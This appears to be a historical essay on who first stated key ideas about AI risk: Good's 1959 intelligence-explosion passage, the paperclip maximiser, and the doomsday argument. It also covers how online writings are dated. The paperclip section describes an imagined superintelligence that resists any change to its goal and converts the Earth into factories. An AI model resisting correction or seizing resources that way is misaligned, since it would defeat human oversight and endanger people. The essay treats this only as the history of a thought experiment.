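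Von Neumann solved the puzzle with a design on paper. A builder makes whatever a set of instructions describes, and a copier duplicates the instructions. A controller has the builder make the new machine and the copier produce a second set of instructions, then puts that set into the new machine and releases it. If the instructions describe the builder, copier and controller themselves, the whole assembly reproduces. The instructions can also describe an extra device, and a chance change to that part of the instructions alters the device without stopping reproduction, much like a harmless mutation. He concluded that below a certain level of complication machines can make only simpler machines, while above it they can copy themselves "or even construct higher entities".

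In a lecture in Illinois in December 1949, von Neumann put this more strongly. He said that above a "critical size", which he guessed would be millions of elementary parts, the making of machines by machines "can become explosive", with each machine producing others "more complex and of higher potentialities than itself". By complication he meant the ability to do difficult and involved things, which is close to intelligence. So he had the first two parts of the idea, and the explosion metaphor, ten years before Good.

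In his lecture, though, he did not describe people falling behind the machines or discuss how quickly the process would run. According to *From Idea to Reality*, a history of self-reproducing machines, he was interested in reproduction and evolution as ways to get complex machines that could solve real problems. Few people could have learned of the remark anyway. The 1948 lecture was in print by 1951, but the Illinois lectures did not appear until 1966, nine years after his death.

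The American neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch spoke first in the discussion after von Neumann's lecture at the Hixon Symposium. In *Toward Some Circuitry of Ethical Robots*, a paper he read in New York in September 1952, he described the argument and credited it to von Neumann. He added that a machine able to learn could make others better adapted to their surroundings. But he applied the idea to the past, suggesting that human beings are robots descended from simpler robots "back to the primordial slime". *Acta Biotheoretica* printed the paper in 1956, according to a catalogue record.

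### Good's lecture at IBM

The statistician I. J. Good lectured at an IBM laboratory in Yorktown Heights, New York, on 17 December 1958. IBM issued a text based on the lecture, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959), as research report RC-115 on 2 June 1959. Most of it is about the perceptron, a simple learning machine modelled on nerve cells, and its inventor, the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt. Good was lukewarm about the perceptron. He listed the choice of "a good name" first among Rosenblatt's contributions, and noted that Rosenblatt seemed to have withdrawn all his theorems.

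Good described the explosion on the last page before the references. He supposed that somebody designs a good enough machine, perhaps for 100 million dollars, and puts it to work designing a better one. He wrote that an "explosion" would then "clearly occur". Machines would take over all the problems of science and technology, and people would no longer need to work. Whether this led to a Utopia or to "the extermination of the human race" would depend on how the machines handled the problem. The important thing, he wrote, would be to give them the aim of serving human beings.

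He also expected the change to be sudden. He thought no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was near a "critical size", and that the world would then go very quickly from having no very good machines to having a great many. He favoured research on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers because it would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt. He estimated that developing a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1.5, if it happened within a century at all. Counting from 1959, that gives a range of about 1972 to 1989.

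The passage meets the conditions for a warning, but its argument is thin. Good explains why machines would improve, but not how they would exterminate anyone, beyond implying that they might have the wrong aims. An explosion also requires each design to come more easily than the last, and he gives no reason to think it would.

| Text | Machines build better machines | The process feeds on itself | People fall behind | Extinction may follow |
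|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campbell, 1932 | Yes | Yes, over several generations | Yes | People die out, but invaders kill them |
| Von Neumann, 1948 | Yes | Hinted at | Not discussed | Not discussed |
| Von Neumann, 1949 | Yes | Yes, it "can become explosive" | Not discussed | Not discussed |
| McCulloch, 1952 | Yes | Yes, but as an account of human evolution | Not discussed | Not discussed |
| Good, 1959 | Yes | Yes, an "explosion" | Yes, machines take over science and technology | Yes, depending on the machines |

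Good was the first of these writers to connect all four parts, but he never claimed to be the first to think of an explosion. In the chapter that made the idea famous, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, he found it curious that people so seldom made the point "outside of science fiction". He didn't name the stories he had in mind, but they could have been ones like Campbell's.

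### Which of Good's dates counts?

The famous chapter followed a series of papers, talks and drafts, and writers have dated the idea to several of them.

Good himself traced the idea to 1951. In 1962, and again in the chapter, he referred readers to the IBM report and to his review of an introduction to computing by Douglas Hartree, published in *Reviews of Statistical and Economic Books* (1951). In the review he wrote that a machine would probably go from being a man's intellectual inferior to being his superior "if the machine could do its own programming", and that it might become "a modern oracle". He did not describe a chain of ever better machines, though a generous reader can find the beginnings of the intelligence explosion there. Good was reading his later idea into his earlier words. Skinner called this mistake prolepsis, though he was writing about historians who misread other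 people's work.

The December 1958 lecture has a better claim. The report is only "based on" the lecture, so Good could have added the closing passage in the spring. But he calls a symposium of late November 1958 "recent" and lists an article due in January 1959 as still to be published, so he seems to have written much of the text around the time of the lecture and probably changed little before June. Nothing in the closing passage itself can be dated this way, so its latest possible date remains 2 June 1959, the date IBM put on the report.

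*The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962) appeared in *The Scientist Speculates*, a collection he edited with two colleagues. Good was more detailed and more cheerful here. He imagined a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then one to match a baby at many times the cost, then one to match a baby Newton for a little more money. People would educate this last machine, teach it how it was made and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. An "explosive development in science" would follow, which he guessed would happen in 1978. He conceded that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, but thought it "odds on" that it did not.

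This version no longer mentions the possible extermination of the human race. Good wrote that human scientists "might have to take a back seat", and he worried about unemployment, and about overpopulation once the machines had eliminated disease. He wanted a single machine under the control of the United Nations, in case rival machines came into conflict. But he thought that if America and Russia built the first two, the machines would probably decide to join together.

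Good stated the argument most neatly in his chapter in *Advances in Computers*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. According to a footnote, he based the chapter on talks in October 1962 and January 1963, finished a first draft in April 1963 and amended it slightly in May 1964.

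Good's talks show that he was discussing related matters by then, but not when he wrote the chapter's wording. In one paragraph, he complains that "highly intelligent people can overlook" the explosion. His examples are a remark on British television in August 1962 and a similar one by a speaker at the January 1963 meetings, so he must have written that paragraph after the talks. We have only his word for the dates of the drafts, though he had no obvious reason to misstate them.

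Sources disagree even on the year of publication. A scan of the printed pages, Good (1966), is filed under 1966. Gizmodo's *Why a Superintelligent Machine May Be the Last Thing We Ever Invent* gives 1965, and flyingpenguin's blog post *Good 1964* gives 1964, presumably taken from the footnote. The disagreement does not affect priority, because Good had stated the idea at least five years earlier.

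| Question | Date that answers it |
|---|---|
| When did Good suggest in print that a machine might surpass people? | 1951 |
| When did an audience first hear him describe the explosion? | Probably 17 December 1958 |
| By when had he certainly written about it, and about possible extermination? | 2 June 1959 |
| When did he present it in a book for a wider public? | 1962 |
| When did he finish the text that people usually quote? | May 1964, by his own account |
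| When did that text come out? | 1965 or 1966 |

### Why the 1959 lecture was missed

Reference works still credit the later text. History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* cites the passage from the chapter to support its heading, and Gizmodo calls the same passage "a simple and elegant proof". Both quote Good's statement that the first ultraintelligent machine is "the last invention that man need ever make", but omit his condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Gizmodo marks the omission with an ellipsis, while History of Information ends the quotation with a full stop, which makes the sentence look complete.

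The IBM report was easy to overlook because it was a company research report, not a journal article, and it discussed the future of humanity at the end of a lecture on perceptrons. Good's chapter had a definition, a memorable phrase and a title that named its subject. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge quoted it in his influential 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* to show that people in the 1960s had recognised some of the implications of superhuman intelligence. A web transcription of the chapter followed in 1999.

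Good cited the report in 1962 and again in the chapter, next to the words "intelligence explosion", so anybody who followed the reference would have found it. Muehlhauser's 2012 timeline quotes the 1959 passage and lists Good's papers of 1962, 1965 and 1970 as further reading. *Irving John Good*, an online page of quotations, gives the passage and its page number, 17, but omits the price of the machine. It isn't clear who noticed the passage first. The chapter had already made the idea famous by then, so this was a rediscovery.

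Neglect of the report has affected how people see Good. The chapter begins, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." Good then valued such a machine at perhaps a "megakeynes", a million times one estimate of the economist J. M. Keynes's worth to the world. He added that the value could be positive or negative, since the human race might become redundant. Even so, someone who reads only the chapter will think Good more hopeful than he sounded at IBM, where he mentioned extermination.

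### Did Good get the idea from Turing?

Good and Turing worked together on German codes during the war and, according to Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, on early computer designs. Both later belonged to the Ratio Club, a dining club for people interested in cybernetics. Wellcome Collection's *The Ratio Club* records that Turing joined after the first meeting in 1949 and Good some time after him. They may not have seen much of each other there, since Turing lived in Manchester and said he was unlikely to attend many of the London meetings, in a letter of October 1949 quoted by the Wellcome Library.

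Good's texts show the debt more clearly than the club's records do. In the 1951 review he named Turing when discussing whether suitable programming could make machines think for themselves. Turing had suggested in his 1950 article that a machine might help to make up its own programmes, which is close to Good's threshold for surpassing people. In 1962 Good began with that article and said it had probably encouraged some of the work on learning machines. Because Good had the opportunity to learn from Turing and acknowledged his work, the two men can't count as independent discoverers of the idea that machines might overtake people.

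Turing expected machines to overtake us by learning, not by designing their successors. Good could not have read Turing's lecture before his own talk at IBM, because it was still unprinted, but he might have heard the argument from Turing in person at any time in the previous decade. Still, no surviving text by Turing discussed here describes a machine designing a better one, so Good should get credit for that step unless a letter or note turns up.

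Von Neumann described machines that make better machines, and he and Good both wrote of a "critical size" and an explosion. This suggests that Good borrowed from him, but the Illinois lecture was still unprinted when Good spoke, and Good's 1959 reference list includes only one work by von Neumann, a contribution to a different volume, *Automata Studies*. After 1945 anyone might have borrowed these terms from nuclear physics. Turing had done so in his 1950 article, where he compared a lively mind, in which one idea sets off many more, to an atomic pile above its critical size. Good knew that article well, so he had a source closer to hand than von Neumann.

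Good could also have picked up ideas in conversation, which reference lists rarely record. He evidently talked with Wiener. In the IBM report, Good mentions the model of the nerve cell that McCulloch and Walter Pitts published in 1943, and adds that Wiener had told him the model was based on Wiener's own unpublished work.

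## How is priority settled for writings that authors put online themselves?

IBM numbered and dated the report in which Good described an intelligence explosion, so the year 1959 doesn't depend on his own account. Many later arguments about AI risk first appeared on personal websites and mailing lists, where no publisher or journal fixed the date. Some are harder to date than Butler's letter of 1863. The Christchurch *Press* printed that letter in many identical copies, and nobody could later have altered them all. A web page usually exists in one copy, which its owner can change at any time without leaving a trace.

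In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) argued that the builders of a superintelligent machine must give it human-friendly goals from the start. His website describes the text as "a slightly revised version" of the one in a 2003 volume, but doesn't date the revision. PhilPapers, an index of philosophical writing, has an older copy, in which a technique for moving a mind onto a computer "perseveres" memory, where the website version has "preserves".

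The reference lists differ too. Both copies cite Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. The older copy links to the institute's 2003 web address, while the website copy links to an address the institute adopted about ten years later, around the time it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. So the online text of a 2003 paper contains at least one detail from the 2010s. These edits are harmless, but an author who can make them could also insert a prediction after it had come true.

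Authors also number and date their own versions. *LIST* (Yudkowsky, 1999) invited people who wanted to bring about the technological singularity to join a new mailing list. Yudkowsky marked it "Version: 1.0. Published 4/4/99". He could have rewritten it a year later without changing the number or date. But he also posted it to an existing mailing list, so a historian can compare his date with that of the message.

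A version number is less useful without such a message. Muehlhauser's timeline dates Yudkowsky's essay *Creating Friendly AI* to 2001, while Bostrom's paper gives 2003 for version 1.0. A later reissue, Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, has a name on the front that the institute did not have in either year. Bostrom may have given the year in which he consulted the page, as people often do with undated websites. The best evidence is a message in which a critic, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard, quoted a sentence from the essay. Yudkowsky answered the message on 10 May 2003, so that sentence was online by then, but this doesn't decide between 2001 and 2003.

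Authors can also backdate posts, because most blogging software lets them choose any publication date. Someone can write a post today and date it 2005. When a site's owner dies or stops paying for it, the pages can disappear, and readers may be unable to check what was on them.

### Captures, headers and version histories

The Internet Archive, an American nonprofit, has saved copies of web pages since 1996 and lets the public view them through its Wayback Machine. Each copy carries the date and time when the archive fetched the page. The author has no control over that date, so it is good evidence that the page existed by then, but the page may have appeared earlier. One copy of *Creating Friendly AI* dates from 19 November 2018, some seventeen years after the essay probably first appeared.

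The last capture that lacks a text doesn't reliably show the earliest date the text could have appeared, because the author could have posted it on another page or site that the archive hadn't visited. A capture may also combine a page's text from one year with its pictures from another. Site owners can ask the archive to remove captures. For years the archive also hid its captures of any site that excluded it through robots.txt, a file that lists what automated visitors should leave alone. Someone who bought a lapsed web address could therefore hide the previous owner's pages.

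Mailing lists are often better evidence. A subscriber sends a message to a central address, and software forwards it to the other subscribers. The date in the header comes from the sender's computer, whose clock may be wrong. But other computers record when the message reached them, and subscribers quote it in their replies. To backdate a message, someone would have to alter copies in other people's mailboxes.

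A copy of Yudkowsky's answer to Hibbard, *Re* (Yudkowsky, 2003), survives on a University of Wisconsin website. It carries two times, 12:14 a.m. on 10 May from the sender's computer and 6:33 a.m. the same day from the recipient's mailbox. Replies are just as helpful for dating a message. Hibbard (2003), in *Re*, quoted a message that Yudkowsky had sent the day before, so those words existed by 30 May 2003 whatever happened to the original.

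Archives of mailing lists can still mislead, because the people who maintain them sometimes change the text. In the archive of SL4, a mailing list he founded for discussing superintelligent machines, Yudkowsky (2004) signs *Re* as a research fellow of the Singularity Institute but gives a web address that the institute adopted years later. Another message signed by Yudkowsky and headed *Re*, from May 2002, has the same address. A historian who dated these messages from their contents would place them about a decade too late or suspect a forgery.

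The explanation is probably innocent. According to the footers on both pages, a program regenerated the archive on 17 July 2013, and somebody presumably replaced the old address throughout so that the links would keep working. Yudkowsky's signature in the Wisconsin copy has the old address, which supports this. That copy is of a different message, so the comparison is indirect, but the maintainers of the SL4 archive couldn't edit the mailbox it comes from.

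Researchers who post their papers on arXiv, a free server for scientific papers, have a stronger record. The server itself dates each submission and keeps the earlier versions, so readers can check whether an idea was in the first one. Many readers instead cite the year of the first version but read the latest, so an idea added in the third version gets the date of the first. The date printed on a paper can also be wrong, because some authors use a typesetting command that inserts the current date whenever the server rebuilds the file.

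Dates in code repositories are less reliable than they look. Most programmers record their changes with Git, which stores two dates for each change, when it was written and when it was entered. Both normally come from the user's own computer, and the user can set either by hand, so a person could create a repository today with a history that seems to begin in 2009. Git makes it hard to alter unnoticed a history that other people have already copied, because every entry contains a short code computed from the one before. Changing an old entry changes all the codes after it, and anyone with an earlier copy can see the difference.

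### What a cryptographic timestamp proves

The short code is a hash. A hash function computes a number of fixed length from a file of any length. A crude one might add up the positions of a word's letters in the alphabet, which gives 24 for "cat" (3 + 1 + 20) but also for "act". A good hash function makes such a coincidence practically impossible. SHA-256, a common one, has about 10⁷⁷ possible results. Changing a single comma in a book produces a completely different number, and nobody can work back from the number to the book.

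An author can use a hash to fix a date without showing the text to anyone.

1. The author finishes the file and computes its hash.
2. The author sends the hash, but not the file, to a timestamping service.
3. The service adds the date and time and signs the result with a secret key, or enters the hash in a public record that many people copy, such as a newspaper or the ledger behind the currency Bitcoin.
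4. Years later the author produces the file. Anyone can compute its hash again, compare it with the recorded one and check the date.

A service can handle many files at once by hashing them in pairs, then hashing pairs of those hashes, and so on until one hash remains, which it publishes. To show that a file was among a million, the author needs about 20 of the intermediate hashes, because each round of pairing halves the number of hashes and a million reaches one in about 20 rounds.

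If the hashes match, the file existed by the recorded date, so a timestamp gives the latest date on which the text could have been written. The author can also establish the earliest date by including something nobody could have known beforehand, such as the day's closing share prices. Together, these can date a text to a single day, which historians can do for almost none of the typescripts and pamphlets discussed earlier.

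The timestamp doesn't prove who wrote the file, since someone who steals a manuscript can timestamp it before its author does. Nor does it prove originality, since the author may have copied the text from an older book. An author can also cheat by choosing what to reveal, for example by timestamping a thousand contradictory predictions and producing only the one that came true.

Timestamping a hash also has practical weaknesses. The author has to keep the exact file, because saving it again in a newer program usually changes the hash. Hash functions can also become insecure. In 2017, researchers at Google and at CWI, a Dutch research institute, produced two different documents with the same hash under an older function, SHA-1. With such a pair, a person could timestamp one document and later claim to have timestamped the other. A hash also conceals the text, so publishing only the hash does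 not warn the public, just as Wiener's unprinted essay did not.

### The Extropians mailing list

The people who discussed AI risk online in the 1990s don't seem to have timestamped anything in this way, so their claims to priority depend on mailing-list archives. The most important archive is that of the Extropians, technology enthusiasts who started their list in 1991 and hoped that people would overcome ageing and the other limits of human biology. In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Muehlhauser wrote that the list's members had proposed many important new ideas, which Bostrom, Yudkowsky and others later developed in public.

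Muehlhauser's timeline stops in 1993. He explained that the subscribers had agreed to keep the discussions from before 1998 private, and he thought it would be nearly impossible to get permission from everyone involved to make them public. He had collected what he could find from 1998 onwards and put it online.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer, replied that the archive also contained posts from 1996 and 1997. He asked why these were supposed to be private, and the answer was "I probably got the year wrong." Wei Dai had also noticed that the archive's site used a robots.txt file to keep search engines out, so none of the posts showed up in Google. He put a complete copy on another site, which search engines could index.

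Before 2012, someone who searched the web for an early statement of an idea about AI would have found nothing from this archive, and could easily have concluded that nobody had made one. The mirror made the messages from 1996 onward searchable. The first years of the list still seem to be private, so an Extropian may have stated any of these ideas in 1992 without the public knowing.

Historians can date some online messages, such as *The Doomsday argument* (Bostrom, 1997), a post about a statistical argument that humanity may not last long. Its header gives Sunday, 13 July 1997, at 15:14 Mountain time, and that day was a Sunday. Bostrom mentions a book from 1996, so the post can't be earlier than that year. He also recalls that the list had discussed the subject about half a year before, which someone could check against earlier posts. The footer shows that a program built the archive page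 in November 2002, so the message is no later than that even if the header is wrong.

Bostrom also linked to a paper he said he had written recently. The link includes the number 140797, which looks like 14 July 1997, the day after the message. Time zones don't explain the difference, because 15:14 in the Mountain states was 22:14 in London, where Bostrom had his university address, and still 13 July. He may have labelled the folder a day ahead, or the number may not be a date. Authors name their own folders, so a date in a link is no better evidence than a date at the top of a page.

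Copies that subscribers made are a useful check on the archive. The economist Robin Hanson put fifteen posts on his own website from a debate in which Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) discussed Vinge's ideas about the singularity. His heading dates the debate from 6 to 19 September, but his list ends with a post from 20 September, perhaps because the last writer was in a time zone where it was already the next day. Such a difference could matter if two people posted the same idea within hours of each other. The first post, by the programmer Hal Finney, has a header date of 7 September, but Finney notes that he had already sent it to the list on 21 July, so a header gives only the latest possible date for the text.

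Archived messages can also help to date web pages. In March 1999 Yudkowsky ended a message, *Re*, with links to two of his essays, which shows that he had put something at those addresses by then. One file name includes "temp", so he probably meant to replace that file, and the essay that people read later may be quite different. The message itself is a firmer record of what he thought at the time. In it, he called the way superintelligent beings would treat people "a fifty-fifty coinflip".

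### Who thought of the paperclip maximiser?

The paperclip maximiser is an imagined AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. Because it is far more intelligent than people, it takes over the world and turns everything into paperclips or factories that make them. The example is meant to show that a machine could destroy humanity without hating anyone, simply because people are in the way or made of useful material.

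Yudkowsky's message to the Extropians list on 11 March 2003 seems to be the earliest known public use of the paperclip example. He wrote that the hostile AIs he worried about would have none of the qualities under discussion except "pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips". He mentioned the paperclips in passing and didn't say how the AI would come to want them.

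Bostrom used the paperclip example twice in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He first wrote that a superintelligence could have a completely arbitrary goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, and would resist any attempt to change it. He later used the example to show what might happen if well-meaning programmers made a big mistake in designing the machine's goals. The AI would convert the whole Earth into paperclip factories, and then more and more of space. Both passages have the same wording on PhilPapers and on his website, so his later revisions didn't affect them.

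The paper is harder to date than the message. Bostrom cites an experiment of Yudkowsky's from 2002, so he finished the text no earlier than that year. According to a chronology that an AI model compiled for a forum user, the conference where he presented it ran from 28 July to 2 August 2003 in Baden-Baden. According to the same chronology, the paper is missing from the Wayback Machine's 29 July capture of his homepage but listed in the 5 August capture. If so, he published it nearly five months after Yudkowsky's message of 11 March. But academics usually submit conference papers months in advance, so Bostrom could have written the passages before or after that date.

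Machine-written research of this kind needs checking. The same chronology dates the first discussion of paperclips on SL4 to June 2004, but Yudkowsky wrote there on 15 February 2004 about a mind that wanted only paperclips, telling another member that people who want anything else "should not build a paperclip optimization process, of course". The mistake doesn't change who came first. But the chronology also reports no mention of paperclips on either list before March 2003, and a search that missed the February 2004 message could have missed earlier ones too.

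On Sam Harris's podcast in 2018, Yudkowsky said that as far as he knew the paperclip idea was his, and that if it came from the mailing list, he had been the first there to say "paperclips". In 2023 he offered 200 dollars to anyone who could find the original message, which he remembered as earlier and fuller. Nobody appears to have found it. In his paper, Bostrom uses the example without crediting anyone or presenting it as his own invention.

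The editors of the wiki on LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky founded, have changed their account of where the paperclip maximizer came from. According to the revisions of LessWrong's *paperclip maximizer*, they first credited Bostrom's 2003 paper, then conversations between Yudkowsky and Bostrom in about 2003, and then Yudkowsky's mention on the Extropians list. Anyone who quotes the wiki without giving the date of the revision could be repeating any of the three accounts.

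The editors also renamed the page "squiggle maximizer" and changed its account of what the example meant. Many readers had thought it showed that people might give an AI the wrong goal. An editor wrote that the original lesson was instead that people might give an AI a sensible goal, but its internal workings could settle on an arbitrary one that nobody chose. A later editor changed this to say that Yudkowsky "has since stated" that this was what he meant. The new wording is better because he was describing in 2018 what he had meant some fifteen years before.

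The texts from 2003 only partly support Yudkowsky's memory. His March message fits either reading, since he doesn't explain where the AI's goal comes from. On 29 May, in a passage that Hibbard quoted in his reply, Yudkowsky attacked the idea of training an AI to value happy human faces and voices. He argued that such an AI could satisfy its goal with "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". These are close to the tiny paperclip-shaped molecules that he later said he had in mind. But the mannequins satisfy the goal that the AI's trainers gave it, so the danger comes from a badly chosen goal, as in Bostrom's paper.

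Yudkowsky therefore has priority for using the paperclip example publicly, unless someone finds an earlier text. Nobody can say which of the two men thought of it first, because Bostrom may have written his paper at any time between 2002 and the summer of 2003.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky probably did not come up with the paperclip example independently. They had been reading each other's work for years. Yudkowsky (1998) replied to Bostrom on 6 December 1998 about whether a superintelligence would be moral, and Bostrom cited Yudkowsky's work twice in his 2003 paper. Paperclips are also an odd choice of example, which suggests borrowing or a shared source. Coincidence is still possible, since paperclips are an obvious example of something trivial that factories make in large numbers. But a conversation between the two would explain the facts at least as well, and it would not be in any archive.

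Bostrom had stated the premise of the paperclip maximiser by December 1998, more than four years before either he or Yudkowsky is known to have mentioned paperclips. In the 1998 exchange, Yudkowsky had argued that if something were truly moral, beings more intelligent than us would be bound to do it. Bostrom answered that he was "not at all certain" that superintelligence implied morality, and pointed out that some very intelligent people are very wicked. Muehlhauser's timeline traces the danger of a machine that follows its instructions too well back to 1947, when Jack Williamson published *With Folded Hands*, a story about robots that guard people from harm so zealously that they lobotomise anyone who resists.

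## Was the doomsday argument discovered independently?

The doomsday argument, which Bostrom presented to the Extropians in 1997, had spread by word of mouth for several years before anyone printed it. According to the argument, your place in the order of human births implies that humanity will probably end sooner than you thought. In *Anthropic Bias* (2002), Bostrom writes that people have discovered it independently "many times over". The main claimants are the physicists Brandon Carter, Holger Bech Nielsen and Richard Gott, and the philosopher John Leslie.

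### How the argument works

Suppose you have two urns in front of you. One holds ten balls numbered 1 to 10, the other holds a million balls numbered 1 to 1,000,000, and you can't tell which is which. You choose an urn by tossing a fair coin, draw a ball at random and find that it is number 7. The small urn would produce that ball one time in ten, the large one only one time in a million. Bayes' rule tells you to multiply the starting probability of each urn by the chance that it would have produced what you saw, and then to divide by the sum of the two products:

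(0.5 × 1/10) ÷ (0.5 × 1/10 + 0.5 × 1/1,000,000) ≈ 0.99999

The probability that you chose the small urn has risen from 0.5 to about 0.99999.

The argument compares possible human histories to urns and people to the balls in them. In Bostrom's example, either 200 billion or 200 trillion people will have lived by the time humanity ends, and you start out 95 per cent sure of the larger number. You are roughly the 60 billionth person to be born. Someone picked at random from the smaller total is a thousand times as likely to have that place as someone picked from the larger. The odds of the smaller total therefore change from 5:95 to 5,000:95, and its probability rises from 5 per cent to about 98 per cent.

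The doomsday argument raises a person's existing estimate of the risk of extinction, whether from nuclear weapons, engineered diseases or anything else. It is not in itself a warning of technological extinction, since it doesn't specify a cause. Leslie (1996) wrote in *The end is nigh* that he had been inclined to put the risk of extinction within five centuries at about 5 per cent, but raised it to 40 per cent after weighing the dangers in the light of the argument.

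Many people dispute the calculation's assumption that you should reason as if you were drawn at random from everyone who will ever live. Kopf, Krtouš and Page (1994), in *Too Soon for Doom Gloom?*, compare human histories to roads with different numbers of houses. Suppose one road has ten houses and another has a million. If you toss a coin to choose a road, pick a house on it at random and get number 7, you are almost certainly on the short road. But if you pick at random from all the houses on both roads and get number 7, the two roads are equally likely, because each has exactly one number 7. They think the second procedure is the better model of finding yourself alive. A longer history contains more people you might have been, and this exactly cancels the shift towards an early end.

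Bostrom also thinks the argument "ultimately fails", but for a different reason. According to *Doomsday rings twice*, a paper on a later, related argument, he objects that the result depends too heavily on whom you count among the observers you might have been. Olum (2000) illustrates the problem in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers* with an example in which the probability of a coin toss's outcome depends on whether chimpanzees count as observers.

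### What Carter said and what he printed

Carter, who worked at the Paris Observatory, had already named the anthropic principle in 1974. Under this principle, we must allow for the fact that we can only observe conditions in which observers exist. In *Doomsday Revisited*, written for his eightieth birthday, Carter (2022) recalls that he first presented his argument applying the principle to the human future when he was half that age, which would have been in about 1982, at a Cambridge meeting organised by Martin Rees. Leslie, in a 1994 article, *Anthropic Prediction*, says that Carter explored the theme in a 1983 lecture but left it out of the printed version.

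The printed version, Carter's *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution* (1983), is about the past. Carter noticed that intelligent life took about four billion years to evolve on Earth, close to half the Sun's expected life of ten billion years, though the two have no obvious connection. He argued that intelligence would normally take far longer to evolve than a star lasts, so it hardly ever appears, and we are one of the rare cases where it evolved in time.

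The human future comes up only in a discussion printed after the paper. The astronomer William McCrea asked whether Carter's scheme needed some catastrophe. Carter answered that he preferred "cut-off" for limits such as the death of the Sun, and that "catastrophe" would better suit a man-made ecological disaster. He said such a disaster "might well be discussed with reference to the anthropic principle" but had nothing directly to do with what he had presented "on this occasion".

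This reply would be strange if Carter had just presented the doomsday argument in that lecture. He may have written the reply up afterwards to fit the shortened paper, which is compatible with Leslie's account. Or he may have presented the argument at a different meeting, as his memory of Cambridge suggests. Someone who was there, or a set of notes, could settle the question. Either way, the reply is evidence that by 1983 Carter had connected the anthropic principle with a human-made disaster. It doesn't state the doomsday argument, so nobody could have learned the argument from it.

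Bostrom's early writings don't much narrow down when Carter thought of the argument. In *Investigations into the Doomsday Argument* (1996), Bostrom wrote that Carter had thought of it "some fifteen years ago". He repeated the phrase in his July 1997 post, when it referred to a different year.

Carter said in 2022 that he did not publish because he found a mistake in his population model. He had assumed that humanity had always doubled about once every 35 years, which would make the number of people who have ever lived roughly equal to the number now alive. If we should expect about as many people to come after us as came before, that would leave room for only a few more generations. Before he could publish, he saw from United Nations estimates that growth had been much slower in the past. About ten times as many people had lived as were then alive, so he could expect something like 100 billion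 more.

This correction makes the argument less alarming without refuting it, and Leslie says that Carter had defended the argument ever since the lecture. Carter now finds some comfort in it. A world war in the near future would kill only about a tenth of all the future people he expects, so he thinks we are fairly unlikely to be among the dead. Carter wrote his explanation forty years later, and it may well be neater than what actually happened, but he gains nothing by admitting an error.

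### What Leslie owed to Carter

Leslie published the argument in 1989, in the article "Risking the World's End" in the *Bulletin of the Canadian Nuclear Society* and in his book *Universes*. He had not heard Carter's lecture, but according to Bostrom, Leslie had heard rumours of Carter's discovery from the physicist Frank Tipler. This is plausible, because Carter and Tipler knew each other's field well, and Carter's 1983 paper cites a book by Tipler and John Barrow that was still in preparation.

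Leslie clearly did not discover the doomsday argument independently, and he never claimed to. He had the opportunity to learn of the idea, and he has said repeatedly that he did. In *Risking human extinction* (1999), he calls it an argument "originated by the cosmologist Brandon Carter".

Leslie had been told the conclusion and had some idea of the reasoning, but he had to work out the rest himself. He compared our position to that of someone whose name is among the first three drawn from a hat. Suppose you think there is a 2 per cent chance that the hat held ten names and a 98 per cent chance that it held a thousand. If your name is among the first three drawn, the probability that it held ten rises to about 67 per cent. Leslie's example showed that the argument only shifts an earlier estimate, so somebody who starts out extremely confident that humanity will last may stay fairly confident.

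Leslie may have invented a slightly different argument instead of reconstructing Carter's. In *What, Precisely, Is Carter's Doomsday Argument?* (2018), the mathematician Randall McCutcheon quotes Leslie's admission that he was "working only from rumours", and argues that the version with urns is cruder than Carter's. In his published work, Carter used Bayes' rule to compare theories about how the world works, not to guess the outcome of a chance event. McCutcheon therefore uses the evidence to update beliefs about what share of species like ours die out early.

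The two versions give different probabilities. Suppose 200 billion people will ever live if humanity ends early and 200 trillion if it ends late, and both seem equally likely at the start. The urn version raises the probability of an early end to 99.9 per cent. McCutcheon's version raises it to about 86 per cent if every possible share of species dying early seems equally plausible beforehand, and to about 66 per cent if shares near one half seem more plausible than extreme ones. If you were certain that exactly half of all such species die early, your birth rank would not change the probability.

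Carter had published nothing on the doomsday argument, so McCutcheon was extrapolating from his work on other subjects. Leslie, however, reports a letter that counts against McCutcheon's view, in which Carter told him that his use of Bayes' rule "correctly represents" the reasoning. Leslie is our only source for this and had an interest in its being true, but he printed it while Carter was alive and could object. The letter makes it likely that Carter and Leslie had the same argument in mind, even if Carter would have stated it more carefully.

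### Nielsen and the problem of Tipler

Nielsen, a Danish physicist, also published the argument in 1989, in six pages of a long paper on particle physics in a Polish journal. He predicted that the human race would die out or shrink considerably within a few hundred years. Kopf and colleagues say that he reached the argument independently, as does Olum.

Bostrom is less sure, and notes that Nielsen "might have been influenced by Tipler", but doesn't say why he thinks so. If Tipler told Leslie about Carter's idea, he could also have told other physicists in conversations that left no record. Leslie thought that Nielsen had failed to see that the argument only shifts a starting probability, and he found the same fault in a calculation by Barrow and Tipler, who had concluded that life on Earth would probably last no more than another 41,000 years. The shared mistake is weak evidence that Nielsen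 got the idea from Tipler, because forgetting the starting probability is among the most common mistakes in statistics and two physicists could easily make it separately.

So the claim that Nielsen discovered the argument independently has been neither proved nor disproved. Kopf and colleagues thank Carter, Leslie and Gott for long replies to their draft but don't mention hearing from Nielsen, so they may have taken his independence for granted. A note from Nielsen about where he got the idea would be better evidence than anyone else's opinion.

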